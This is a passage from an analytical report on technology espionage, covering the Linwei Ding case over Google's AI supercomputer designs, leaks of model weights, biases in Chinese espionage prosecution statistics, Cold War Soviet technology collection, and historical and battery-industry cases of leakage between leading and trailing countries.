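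The two countries probably differ most in disclosure. An American prosecution makes a theft public, and labs that want tighter export controls have a reason to publish their evidence. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have also had to disclose cyberattacks that would matter to investors. Chinese companies report serious incidents to the authorities, who decide whether anyone else hears about them. American agencies classify their successful operations, and the public learned of the NSA's operation against Huawei only because Edward Snowden leaked documents about it.

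Many American victims keep quiet too. A list of Chinese espionage incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) includes an attack that Google announced in January 2010. The intruders had also broken into more than 30 other American companies, most of which never confirmed it. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied employees' discussions of its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

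### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The most important AI case to reach a jury is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He avoided immediate detection, according to the original indictment, by pasting the text into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those.

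The documents described how Google builds the supercomputers it uses to train and run large models. They covered the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip Google designs, as well as its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The documents were algorithmic secrets in this report's terms and included no trained model.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese startup, and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a Shanghai talent plan, one of the government programmes that recruit experts to work in China, and promised China "computing power infrastructure capabilities that are on par with the international level". That December,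 less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025, the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* announced a second indictment, which raised the total to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison. Each espionage count carries up to 15, but prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or one of its entities or agents.

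At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that prosecutors had no evidence that he meant to use the documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). According to The Wire China, prosecutors also offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. The jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026).

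In June Judge Vince Chhabria denied Ding an acquittal or a new trial but put off deciding whether the government had proved an intent to benefit China (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he threw out all seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

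On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports of the fine differ. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. Ding has appealed his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts reinstated.

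In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, a start-up programme called MiraclePlus that had invested in it, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. That distinction decided the espionage counts, but it matters less for leakage, because the Chinese state has broad powers over companies and technology that reached a private start-up could still help China as a whole. A more serious doubt is whether Google's designs ever helped anyone build anything. The trial established that Ding copied the documents,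 but not that another engineer ever read them.

### Other prosecutions, and the missing weights

An FBI official called Ding's January 2026 conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges. By that account, no American court had previously convicted anyone of stealing AI technology for a foreign government. Chhabria has since overturned the conviction.

Prosecutors have had more success against individuals than against Chinese companies. Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's self-driving car project, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing trade secrets before leaving for a Chinese car maker. In the largest chip case, the Justice Department charged the state-owned Fujian Jinhua in 2018 with taking memory-chip designs from the American company Micron through a Taiwanese partner, UMC. UMC pleaded guilty and paid a $60 million fine, but a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

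Another state-owned company, Pangang, avoided conviction in July 2026, when prosecutors permanently dropped their case a week into the trial without giving a reason. The case concerned DuPont's method for making a white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that Walter Liew, the engineer who allegedly supplied the method, was sentenced to 15 years in 2014. The charges against Pangang were the first against a Chinese state-owned enterprise under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law that covers both of the offences in Ding's case. Prosecutors had spent years trying to serve the company with a summons.

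The clearest proof of state involvement comes from outside AI. In November 2021, a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring and attempting to steal jet engine trade secrets. His case is among the China-related cases that the USC US-China Institute reproduces from the Justice Department. In November 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) also won an economic espionage conviction over fibre lasers. Some chip thieves have no connection to China. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* describes a conspiracy in Arizona to steal semiconductor designs.

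None of these cases involves model weights, let alone a state taking the weights of a frontier model. Two well-known leaks of weights came to light because the people responsible published the files. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model on an internet forum, although the company had offered it only to approved researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked one of the French developer's models. An intelligence service would keep its copy secret. Since the labs admit that they cannot stop the most capable states, the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen frontier weights.

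### Who gets counted and who gets charged

The CSIS list, the best-known attempt to count Chinese espionage, contains 224 incidents aimed at the United States since 2000, all from public sources. It leaves out spying on American companies inside China, smuggling, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. Where CSIS could identify the actor and intent, 49% of incidents directly involved Chinese military or government employees and 41% involved private Chinese citizens. Commercial technology was a target in 54%.

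CSIS warns that the list probably understates the problem, and that the rise after 2009 may reflect more reporting as well as more spying. Some entries also need checking. Two incidents are listed twice: an intrusion into NASA networks, described in identical words under April 2005 and April 2006, and the hacking of 23 gas pipeline companies. One entry concerns secrets intended for Nippon Paint, a Japanese company, in Shanghai. Another says two engineers conspired to steal chip designs, but a jury acquitted them on some counts and deadlocked on the rest, and prosecutors then dropped the case. Correcting these entries would change the total only slightly. The larger limitation for comparing the two countries is that CSIS did not set out to count American espionage against China.

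Journalists at MIT Technology Review examined the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022. The department said the initiative was meant to prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, and to protect infrastructure and supply chains. The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* describes how the journalists built a database of cases from official announcements, court records and interviews. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, about a quarter of whom had been convicted. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

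The weakest cases concerned universities. Prosecutors had indicted about 20 US-based academics but charged only one with stealing secrets, according to The Wire China. Most of the charges concerned paperwork errors or alleged false statements, and Law360's *'Overheated'* counted more dismissals than convictions. The low overall conviction rate is harder to interpret, because many of the accused hackers live in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

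In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, the lawyer Andrew Kim looked for bias in prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, using court records and inferring defendants' ethnicity from their names. People of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards. More theft or more suspicion could explain the increase. Case outcomes help to separate the two, since prosecutors who apply a lower standard to one group should lose more of their cases against it. Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act* reports that defendants of Chinese heritage faced more counts on average and were more likely to be acquitted or have their cases dismissed. Those convicted tended to receive harsher sentences.

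Kim's later study, for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans, covered 276 defendants in 190 cases from 1996 to 2020. More than 20% of the defendants of Chinese descent were never convicted of espionage or another serious crime. South China Morning Post's *US espionage prosecutions ‘discriminatory’ against Chinese and Asian defendants* also reports this figure. Kim found that the Justice Department issued press releases for about 80% of cases against people with Asian names and about half of those against people with Western names. A journalist who relied on press releases would therefore overestimate the Chinese share of defendants.

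Just under half of Kim's defendants were accused of stealing for China's benefit, a share MIT Technology Review called far lower than the figures officials had used to justify the initiative. The department had said about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions and around 60% of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China. The figures differ partly because Kim combined both offences and went back to 1996, when far fewer defendants were of Chinese descent.

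While the initiative was running, a government spokesman defended it by citing nine economic espionage prosecutions and seven trade-secret cases linked to China. When Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the initiative in February 2022, he said he had seen no sign that bias had driven its decisions. But he acknowledged that grouping cases under that name had created a harmful perception that the department used a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China.

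Other analysts consider the threat systematic. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) argues that espionage was a significant part of the Thousand Talents Program, which China began in 2008 to attract scientists. It cites a newspaper report that 600 of the program's recruits worked for American companies. Convictions such as Xu's support the view that some theft is state policy, but they don't show what most of those recruits did.

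Even severe bias in prosecutions has limited bearing on the question of which way technology leaks. If the FBI watches Chinese engineers more closely than Israeli or French ones, its cases will overstate China's share of thefts from the United States. American thefts from China are not in those statistics, so fairer prosecutions would not reveal them.

### Correcting the count

An example with invented numbers shows how much disclosure can matter. Suppose the public knows of 20 Chinese thefts from American companies and one American theft from a Chinese company. If a theft from an American company has a 20% chance of becoming public, 20 public cases suggest about 100 thefts. If the chance is 2% for a theft from a Chinese company, one public case suggests about 50. The estimated ratio of actual thefts is then about 2 to 1, compared with 20 to 1 in the public record.

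| How many times likelier a theft from an American company is to become public | Estimated Chinese thefts to American thefts |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 20 to 1 |
| 5 times | 4 to 1 |
| 10 times | 2 to 1 |
| 20 times | 1 to 1 |
| 40 times | 1 to 2 |

A factor of ten is plausible, since thefts from American companies would only have to be twice as likely to pass two of the steps and two and a half times as likely to pass the third. But nobody has measured the factor, and a count of one is a poor basis for an estimate. If three American thefts had happened to come to light instead of one, the tenfold correction would give 100 Chinese thefts to 150 American ones. False accusations would also change the result. If five of the 20 Chinese cases were mistaken, the ratio would fall from 2:1 to 1.5:1.

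No American thefts of AI models are publicly known, so multiplying the count to allow for undisclosed cases still gives zero. American agencies may have carried out none, but if each theft had a 2% chance of becoming public, they could have carried out 34 and there would still be an even chance that none had been disclosed. Evidence about motive and access is therefore more informative than the count.

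The public record establishes that AI technology leaks from the United States to China, whatever American agencies may have taken in secret. An engineer named Ding copied Google's designs for AI supercomputers while founding a Chinese company, and Chinese labs have collected American models' answers on a huge scale. These cases are less useful for estimating how fast a stolen secret becomes a working system. Ding began copying files in May 2022, but his trial produced no evidence that anyone else received them, so his case provides no estimate of that delay.

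## Technology espionage between open and closed societies in the Cold War

The Cold War is the best-documented earlier case of technology leaking between an open country and a closed one. Because of defectors, declassified files and the Soviet collapse, the public knows far more about it than about AI theft today, but the record is still incomplete. Historians identified a fourth Soviet spy at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American atomic bomb, only some seventy years after he worked there, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019).

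### Moscow's shopping lists

Soviet weapons designers could order Western technology from a central office. Twelve defence industries requested particular documents and machines from the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials), which coordinated weapons development. The VPK turned the requests it approved into lists, set aside money for the items and assigned them to collectors, including the KGB, military intelligence (GRU), East European intelligence services, the trade ministry and the Academy of Sciences.

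The details come from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The paper has no named author, but the CIA apparently wrote it. Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, told a correspondent in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the paper's graphics and style might look familiar.

The KGB's Directorate T handled science and technology. Its officers abroad, known as Line X, usually posed as science attachés or trade officials. In *Duping the Soviets*, Weiss, a former National Security Council official, recalls that known or suspected intelligence officers made up about a third of one 100-person Soviet agricultural delegation. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

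Soviet collectors acquired about 100,000 documents a year, roughly 90% of them unclassified. Studies by and for NASA were their main unclassified source on aerospace and helped Soviet engineers develop a space shuttle very similar to the American one. But the intelligence services supplied about 90% of the acquisitions that the Soviets rated most significant, and more than two-thirds of this material was probably classified, export-controlled or otherwise restricted. Cutting off access to openly available documents would therefore have blocked most Soviet acquisitions, but a much smaller share of the material the Soviets valued.

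The Soviet Union also needed equipment to make what the documents described. Through a separate programme, it bought manufacturing equipment in bulk from traders who falsified licences and set up dummy firms. In about ten years, it obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics.

### The Farewell documents

Many of these figures probably trace back to Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated Line X's acquisitions and gave French intelligence about 4,000 documents under the code name Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981, when Directorate T had been at work for eleven years. Weiss and a few colleagues had suspected an organised campaign, but the officials who set intelligence priorities told them there was no evidence and no interest. Openness had made it easy for the Soviets to collect technology but had not helped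 the Americans notice that they were doing so.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense counted more than 3,500 requirements that the VPK fully met between 1976 and 1980. By the early 1980s, Western material benefited over 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year. It raised the technical level of work already under way in most of them, and shortened or eliminated a stage in more than a thousand. The Soviets estimated that documents on the fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years and $55 million of research.

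These estimates come from Soviet managers, who tended to inflate savings to make themselves look important. The American paper acknowledges this but still calls the totals conservative, partly because they leave out capital costs. Its publishers also had a motive to exaggerate, since they wanted tighter export controls. The programme may not have saved much money. The ministries reported saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs over the five years, from only part of what they received. The VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases, or 2.5 billion over five years at that rate. It probably spent much less, because collectors met only about a third of the requirements each year.

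Weiss gives a much higher success rate, saying that two-thirds to three-quarters of Line X's requirements were met. He may have been thinking instead of the intelligence services' share of all fulfilled requirements, which was 60 to 70%. The two accounts also disagree about how far behind the Soviet Union remained. According to the 1985 paper, the Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, who put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years.

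Theft could save years of research and narrow a gap in weapon quality without getting the next weapon fielded sooner. The 1985 paper found that the basic time needed to field advanced Soviet weapons had stayed about the same. Designers used the stolen material to make weapons more sophisticated and to free resources for other projects.

Vetrov's documents also showed the Americans what Line X still wanted. Weiss proposed supplying it with products that would pass inspection and fail later, and he writes that faulty chips got into Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines onto a gas pipeline. Dujmovic (2016), reviewing David Hoffman's *The Billion Dollar Spy*, calls the best-known part of this story, a CIA-engineered pipeline explosion in 1982, a persistent myth. Weiss's reasoning holds up without the explosion, because if the Soviets discovered the scheme, they would have to distrust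 everything they had stolen. In September 2026, American agencies advised altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, a tactic that works in a similar way.

### What the West took

American intelligence officers had no such access to Soviet factories, so the United States watched and listened from outside. In the mid-1950s, the Eisenhower administration feared that the Soviet Union was building a huge bomber force, but photographs from the U-2 spy plane showed that it was not. Dujmovic cites the historian Christopher Andrew's judgement that the U-2 saved American taxpayers tens of billions of dollars. The saving came from weapons the United States did not need to build. American listening posts also recorded the radio signals that Soviet missiles sent to their engineers during test flights, which helped analysts work out what the missiles could do.

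Neither method involved copying anything, but both eased the worry habryka described in the LessWrong thread, that a rival may be well ahead and nobody can check.

The West could learn some facts about Soviet technology only from insiders. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, first approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station in January 1977. Royden (2003), in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, describes how CIA headquarters repeatedly refused to answer him because it feared a KGB trap. A case officer first met him on New Year's Day 1979. Tolkachev then handed over hundreds of rolls of film, many shot at home during his lunch break, until a former CIA officer betrayed him. The KGB arrested him in 1985, and the Soviet Union executed him the next year.

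At a CIA seminar in May 1979, American military analysts said that Tolkachev's data had saved them "up to five years of R&D time", though almost all the legible material he had supplied by then was in handwritten notes. The Air Force later valued the savings at about $2 billion. He supplied complete documentation on weapons that were not yet operational, which satellites and listening posts might never have provided. Like the estimates of Soviet savings, these figures come from people who had reason to be impressed. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian, has argued that Tolkachev was a KGB deception. Tolkachev's early reports matched what the Americans already knew from photographs and intercepted communications, but a careful deception would also have included true material.

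The F-18 documents and Tolkachev's early notes each supposedly saved up to about five years. Soviet engineers used the documents to build a radar based on the American one, while American engineers mainly learned from the notes what their aircraft and jammers would have to defeat. Trench Art's *The Man Who Ruined the Soviet Warplane Industry* quotes a CIA memorandum calling Tolkachev's information on the jam-proofing of Soviet fighter radars unique, and a Pentagon memorandum crediting him with shaping billions of dollars of American research. The Soviet Union also used stolen documents on the F-14 and F-18 to design countermeasures, but its collectors spent much of their effort on things to copy, including IBM computers and an Intel microprocessor whose part number the Soviets also reproduced.

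The West did sometimes build on Soviet work. In the 1970s, a Lockheed engineer calculated the radar reflections of what became the F-117 stealth aircraft using the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's theory of how edges scatter radio waves. Ufimtsev had published the theory in Moscow in 1962, so nobody had to steal it.

### The atomic bomb

Secrecy did not stop leaks from the Manhattan Project, a wartime military programme whose main laboratory, Los Alamos, was hidden in the New Mexico desert. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Ord (2022), a history of the bomb's development, cites a Soviet estimate that atomic spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages in total.

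Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme one to two years. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, a lead of 49 months. On that estimate, the lead would have been about five to six years without espionage, which therefore shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

The most valuable secrets took few words to convey. Soviet physicists had assumed that a reactor needed a uniform mixture of uranium and moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Such a reactor would not run without enriched uranium, which they did not have. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. The physicists reconsidered and almost immediately found a better arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice. At about the same time, they learned that a reactor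 would produce plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates that espionage saved the Soviets two years, and he attributes most of that to their learning about plutonium then rather than in August 1945.

The detailed design of the plutonium bomb arrived in October 1945, and the Soviets needed almost four more years to explode a copy. The theft lag has two parts:

theft lag = time to obtain + time to put to use

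The Soviet Union took about three months to obtain this design and about 46 months to put it to use. Soviet scientists understood it quickly. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reported a RAND finding that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced by 1940 as any other country's. But the Soviet Union lacked uranium and industrial plant. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The American programme had spent about two-thirds of its $1.8 billion on construction and only 8% on scientific work.

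The Soviets also knew much more about the American bomb program than the Americans knew about theirs. The Moscow Times repeats the claim that Stalin knew of the Manhattan Project long before Harry Truman, who learned of it on becoming president. American forecasts of when the Soviets would have a bomb ranged from two years to never, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and news of the Soviet test shocked almost everyone. Secrecy also revealed information, because the Soviets noticed in 1940 that leading physicists had stopped publishing and inferred that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

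Ord acknowledges that the Soviet success may have depended on unusual conditions. Many spies were communists, and the Soviet Union was then an American ally. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some spies wanted to create a "balance of terror" quickly to prevent the dangers of an American monopoly, a motive similar to the argument that theft makes leads safer. Ord still expects spying to remain effective and hard to stop.

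### The argument over closing American science

By 1982, American officials were considering whether to restrict what universities could publish and which foreigners they could admit to research. In January of that year, Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director, told a scientific meeting that science and national security were hard to balance. Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell, chaired a panel that examined the question.

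*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies panel report, accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American military technology, but found a strong consensus that very little of it came from universities or open scientific communication. In secret briefings to the panel, the intelligence agencies could not point to specific damage from information obtained at universities. The known incidents involved visitors who strayed from their agreed field or itinerary.

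That was weak evidence of safety, as the panel admitted. Measuring the loss would have required tracing information from an American laboratory into a particular Soviet weapon in many cases, and the agencies had only recently begun collecting data. Figures in the 1985 assessment later gave the panel some support. The openly operating academic and scientific collectors met about 20% of the VPK's fulfilled requirements but supplied only about 5% of its most significant acquisitions.

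The panel worried most about know-how, the practical skill that visitors pick up by working on a project for months. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met four conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from science to application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
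- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

For everything else, the panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. Controls would slow American science as well as Soviet espionage, and the panel expected determined collectors to find other channels.

Reagan largely agreed. National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covered federally funded fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It called for the products of this research to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and made classification the main means of control where national security required it. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists,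 warned that the directive contained a loophole. The administration issued the directive in September 1985, the same month as its alarming assessment of Soviet collection, so it evidently thought it could pursue spies and smugglers without closing off university research.

Concern about China has since narrowed this openness. According to the Association of American Universities, a law bars Defense Department funding for universities that conduct fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions.

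The directive offers little guidance on frontier AI labs, because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial development. The panel's four conditions are more useful. Frontier training methods meet the first three because they develop quickly, have military uses, and could soon help a rival if stolen. A method known only inside American labs would also meet the fourth, but restricting one that DeepSeek has already published would protect nothing.

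### From blueprints to weights

The main difference between stolen model weights and a stolen bomb design is how long each takes to use. Soviet engineers who had the design still had to build the bomb, whereas weights are a finished product that a thief with suitable chips and software might run within days. Nearly all of the theft lag would then be the time it takes to obtain the weights.

Stronger security against theft is more valuable for model weights than it was for blueprints. If Fuchs had delivered the final bomb design six months later, the Soviet test might still have taken place on the same day, because the plutonium plant was not ready. A thief who already has the chips can use stolen weights immediately, so a lab that delays the theft by six months sets the thief back by the full six months.

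Algorithmic secrets are more like the atomic ones. Some resemble the uranium lattice, an idea that a hint was enough to suggest. Others resemble the know-how that worried Corson's panel, and acquiring them may require hiring someone who has done the work. In both cases the thief still has to train a model, which takes chips and months but doesn't require building a new industry. Ord estimates that even with Los Alamos-level security, key ideas would leak two months to two years after a breakthrough. That estimate is for ideas, which are easier to smuggle out than a large model's weights.

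China is also better placed to use what it obtains than the Soviet Union was. The 1985 assessment found the Soviets weak at turning advanced designs into equipment they could mass-produce. Chinese AI companies already train and sell competitive models of their own, so their engineers could probably apply a stolen training method quickly.

Stolen AI, however, loses its value sooner. The F-18's radar documents could guide Soviet designers for years, but a stolen model may be out of date within months. To keep up by theft, a country would need either repeated break-ins or a long-term source like Tolkachev, who lasted more than six years.

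The flow of information to the United States has also changed. The Soviet Union published physics papers but kept its best weapons secret, and the CIA needed Tolkachev to learn how its radars worked. Americans can now download the Chinese model Kimi K3 and test it themselves. For models that Chinese labs have not released, American intelligence again depends, as it did in the 1970s, on intercepted messages and insiders who volunteer.

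## Whether theft follows from being ahead or from weak security

During the Cold War, technology leaked mainly from the United States to the Soviet Union, and AI technology now leaks mainly from the United States to China. This may be because the country that is behind has more to gain from stealing, whatever its politics. Or it may be because technology leaks out of whichever country is easier to enter, even if that country is behind. The United States has been both ahead and easier to enter in each rivalry, so neither case shows which reason matters more. Cases where the leader guards its technology, or where the follower doesn't, would be better evidence.

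| | Easy to enter | Well guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Both reasons predict heavy losses: American AI | Position predicts heavy losses, posture light ones: British textile machinery, Chinese tea, Chinese batteries |
| Behind | Position predicts light losses, posture heavy ones: American batteries | Both predict light losses: most Soviet technology, Chinese AI |

To be fair, the test has to define posture by things an observer could check before any theft, such as laws, guards and enforcement. Otherwise anyone could explain a successful theft by saying the victim must have been careless. The test also has to define position for a particular technology, because a country can trail in an industry and still have the best version of one machine.

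### British machines and Chinese tea

Britain had the world's best textile machinery in the late eighteenth century, and other countries had been trying to obtain its methods for decades. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, an Englishman working for the French government, collected samples and tools and enticed skilled workmen to France. Parliament responded by forbidding the export of essential machines and restricting skilled workers' travel. According to Macmillan's *Agents of Industrialization*, artisans could not legally leave Britain until 1825, and nobody could legally export textile machinery until 1843. Fines in the textile trades reached £500.

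Americans got the technology anyway, though machines alone did not help them much. In BackStory's *Piracy and Progress*, the historian Doron Ben-Atar describes how Benjamin Phillips, an English merchant, shipped spinning machines to Philadelphia labelled as Wedgwood china. Phillips died, and nobody there could assemble the machines. Samuel Slater brought the missing skill. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Industrial Espionage Started America’s Cotton Revolution*, he left for New York in 1789, attracted by bounties for workers who knew how to manufacture cotton. British law also banned the export of drawings of the machinery, so he relied on his memory, and by the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island.

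Francis Lowell, a rich Bostonian, later talked his way into factories in Scotland and Manchester, where his hosts thought him too frail to be a threat. He supposedly wrote notes at night, though Ben-Atar does not know whether he did. In the 1820s his partners used what he had learned to found a mill town in Massachusetts, and within a few decades it was producing cheap cloth as fast as British mills.

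These men had some encouragement. *Trade Secrets* (Ben-Atar, 2004) describes officials and voluntary associations encouraging the smuggling of inventions and artisans while the young United States was setting new standards for protecting inventions at home. *The Real History of Intellectual Piracy*, published by History News Network, objects to using this history to excuse China, because the United States also had unusually strong patents that were open to inventors of every class. That objection concerns how the United States became rich, but textile technology still leaked from the guarded country to the open one.

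Someone who blames theft on weak security could reply that Britain's bans did little to protect its machines. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) found from Board of Trade records that the bans became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the ingenuity of officials. But it was still much harder to take technology from Britain than from the United States, which welcomed foreign artisans. British spies could have toured American mills in 1790 with little trouble, but they would have found almost nothing new. By 1854 American armouries led in making guns by machine, and a British government committee toured them and bought equipment for the rifle factory at Enfield. This was a purchase rather than theft, but the United States had been the more open country throughout, and Britain had something to gain from it only once the Americans had moved ahead.

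China was an even more closed leader in tea. It confined foreigners to a few ports and their surroundings, so in 1848 the East India Company sent the botanist Robert Fortune inland in disguise. He smuggled tea plants to India and recruited experienced Chinese tea makers to go with them. (The native Assam plant eventually mattered more to Indian tea than his Chinese ones did.)

Both cases favour position as the reason for the direction of theft, but they also suggest that guarding delays it. Slater's machines started about 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the spinning frame they copied, and Britain had been buying Chinese tea for nearly two centuries before Fortune's journey. Guarding does not explain all of that delay, because nobody was trying hard to copy for much of it. The cases are also famous because the theft succeeded. Secrets that were kept until they became obsolete produce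 no such stories, so relying on famous cases makes guarded leaders look more prone to leaks than they were.

### Occupied Germany and America's allies

In 1945 Germany led in several military technologies, including large rockets, and the victors took what they wanted. The United States brought over about 1,600 German and Austrian specialists, and the Soviet Union removed more than 2,000 in a single operation in October 1946. Allied teams also recorded industrial processes in German factories, and the US Commerce Department sold their reports to American companies. The case shows an open country and a closed one behaving much alike when both were behind, but it does not test the effect of security, because Germany under occupation could not guard anything. The United States first published its rule against stealing trade secrets to benefit companies in 2014, after American companies had led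 in most technologies for decades.

Allies come closer to a controlled comparison, because they are roughly as open as the United States. GAO's *Economic Espionage* (1996), a statement to the Senate from Congress's auditors, describes the activities of five unnamed allies. One ally's intelligence agency recruited agents at the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms, apparently to help a struggling company at home. Another ally had no foreign intelligence service and got much of its economic intelligence from its companies abroad. A common aim was to build and export advanced weapons without paying for the research.

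In a 1992 statement, GAO called the United States a prime target because it led in research. It listed France and Israel alongside the Soviet Union as countries whose spying had saved them billions of dollars and many years of work. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, made the corresponding point about Europe in 2000, when he wrote that most European technology wasn't worth stealing.

Shared politics evidently did not stop followers from stealing from a leader. But GAO relied on American agencies, which had no reason to list their own operations against allies, and Woolsey was defending those agencies. Security also played some part, since allies do business with American companies and have many legitimate ways to get access to them.

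### Batteries, where China leads

The best present-day comparison is the lithium iron phosphate (LFP) battery, which is cheaper than batteries that use nickel or cobalt. Researchers at the University of Texas identified the material in the 1990s, but Chinese factories now make almost all LFP batteries. According to MERICS's *Chinese restrictions threaten Europe’s hopes of absorbing battery tech*, LFP batteries meet more than half of global demand for electric vehicle batteries.

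The Chinese government has begun to guard this lead. Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025) reports that since July 2025 companies have needed a licence to export methods for making battery cathode (positive electrode) material, including LFP. In October 2025 the government announced wider controls on batteries, graphite anode materials, and related equipment and technology. The government suspended them a month later, after a deal with the United States, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs into January 2027.

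Foreign companies mostly get the technology by paying for it. On 18 November 2026 Ford (2026) announced that its plant in Michigan had shipped its first LFP cells. Ford had talked to battery companies around the world before choosing CATL, the Chinese market leader. A Ford vice-president said CATL was the best supplier to help the company learn to make these cells. Ford owns and runs the plant, and CATL supplies the technology through a licence and services, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Even with that help, Ford took 45 months from announcing the plant to shipping the first cells, and it has cut the planned capacity from 35 gigawatt-hours a year to about 20. The project met some resistance from the US government, whose transport secretary wrote to Ford in September to object to its work with Chinese companies.

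European governments prefer investment, and the European Union offers subsidies to Chinese companies that build factories in Europe, involve local partners and share skills. MERICS doubts that this will transfer much, given the new licences. It also points to Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker that depended on Chinese equipment, struggled to keep its production lines running and went bankrupt in 2025. Companies can also hire experienced Chinese engineers, but the importance of hiring is hard to judge because it is less publicly visible than a licence or a factory.

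In several public cases of battery theft, the technology was headed to China, whereas theft would run out of China if it depended only on who is ahead. The Korea Times (2024) reported that South Korean police wanted prosecutors to indict the Chinese battery maker Svolt and its parent company over technology from Samsung SDI and SK On. Batteries News' *4 indicted under arrest for leaking Samsung SDI’s EV battery technology overseas* reported that South Korean prosecutors said they had stopped a Chinese battery firm from receiving components based on leaked Samsung SDI designs.

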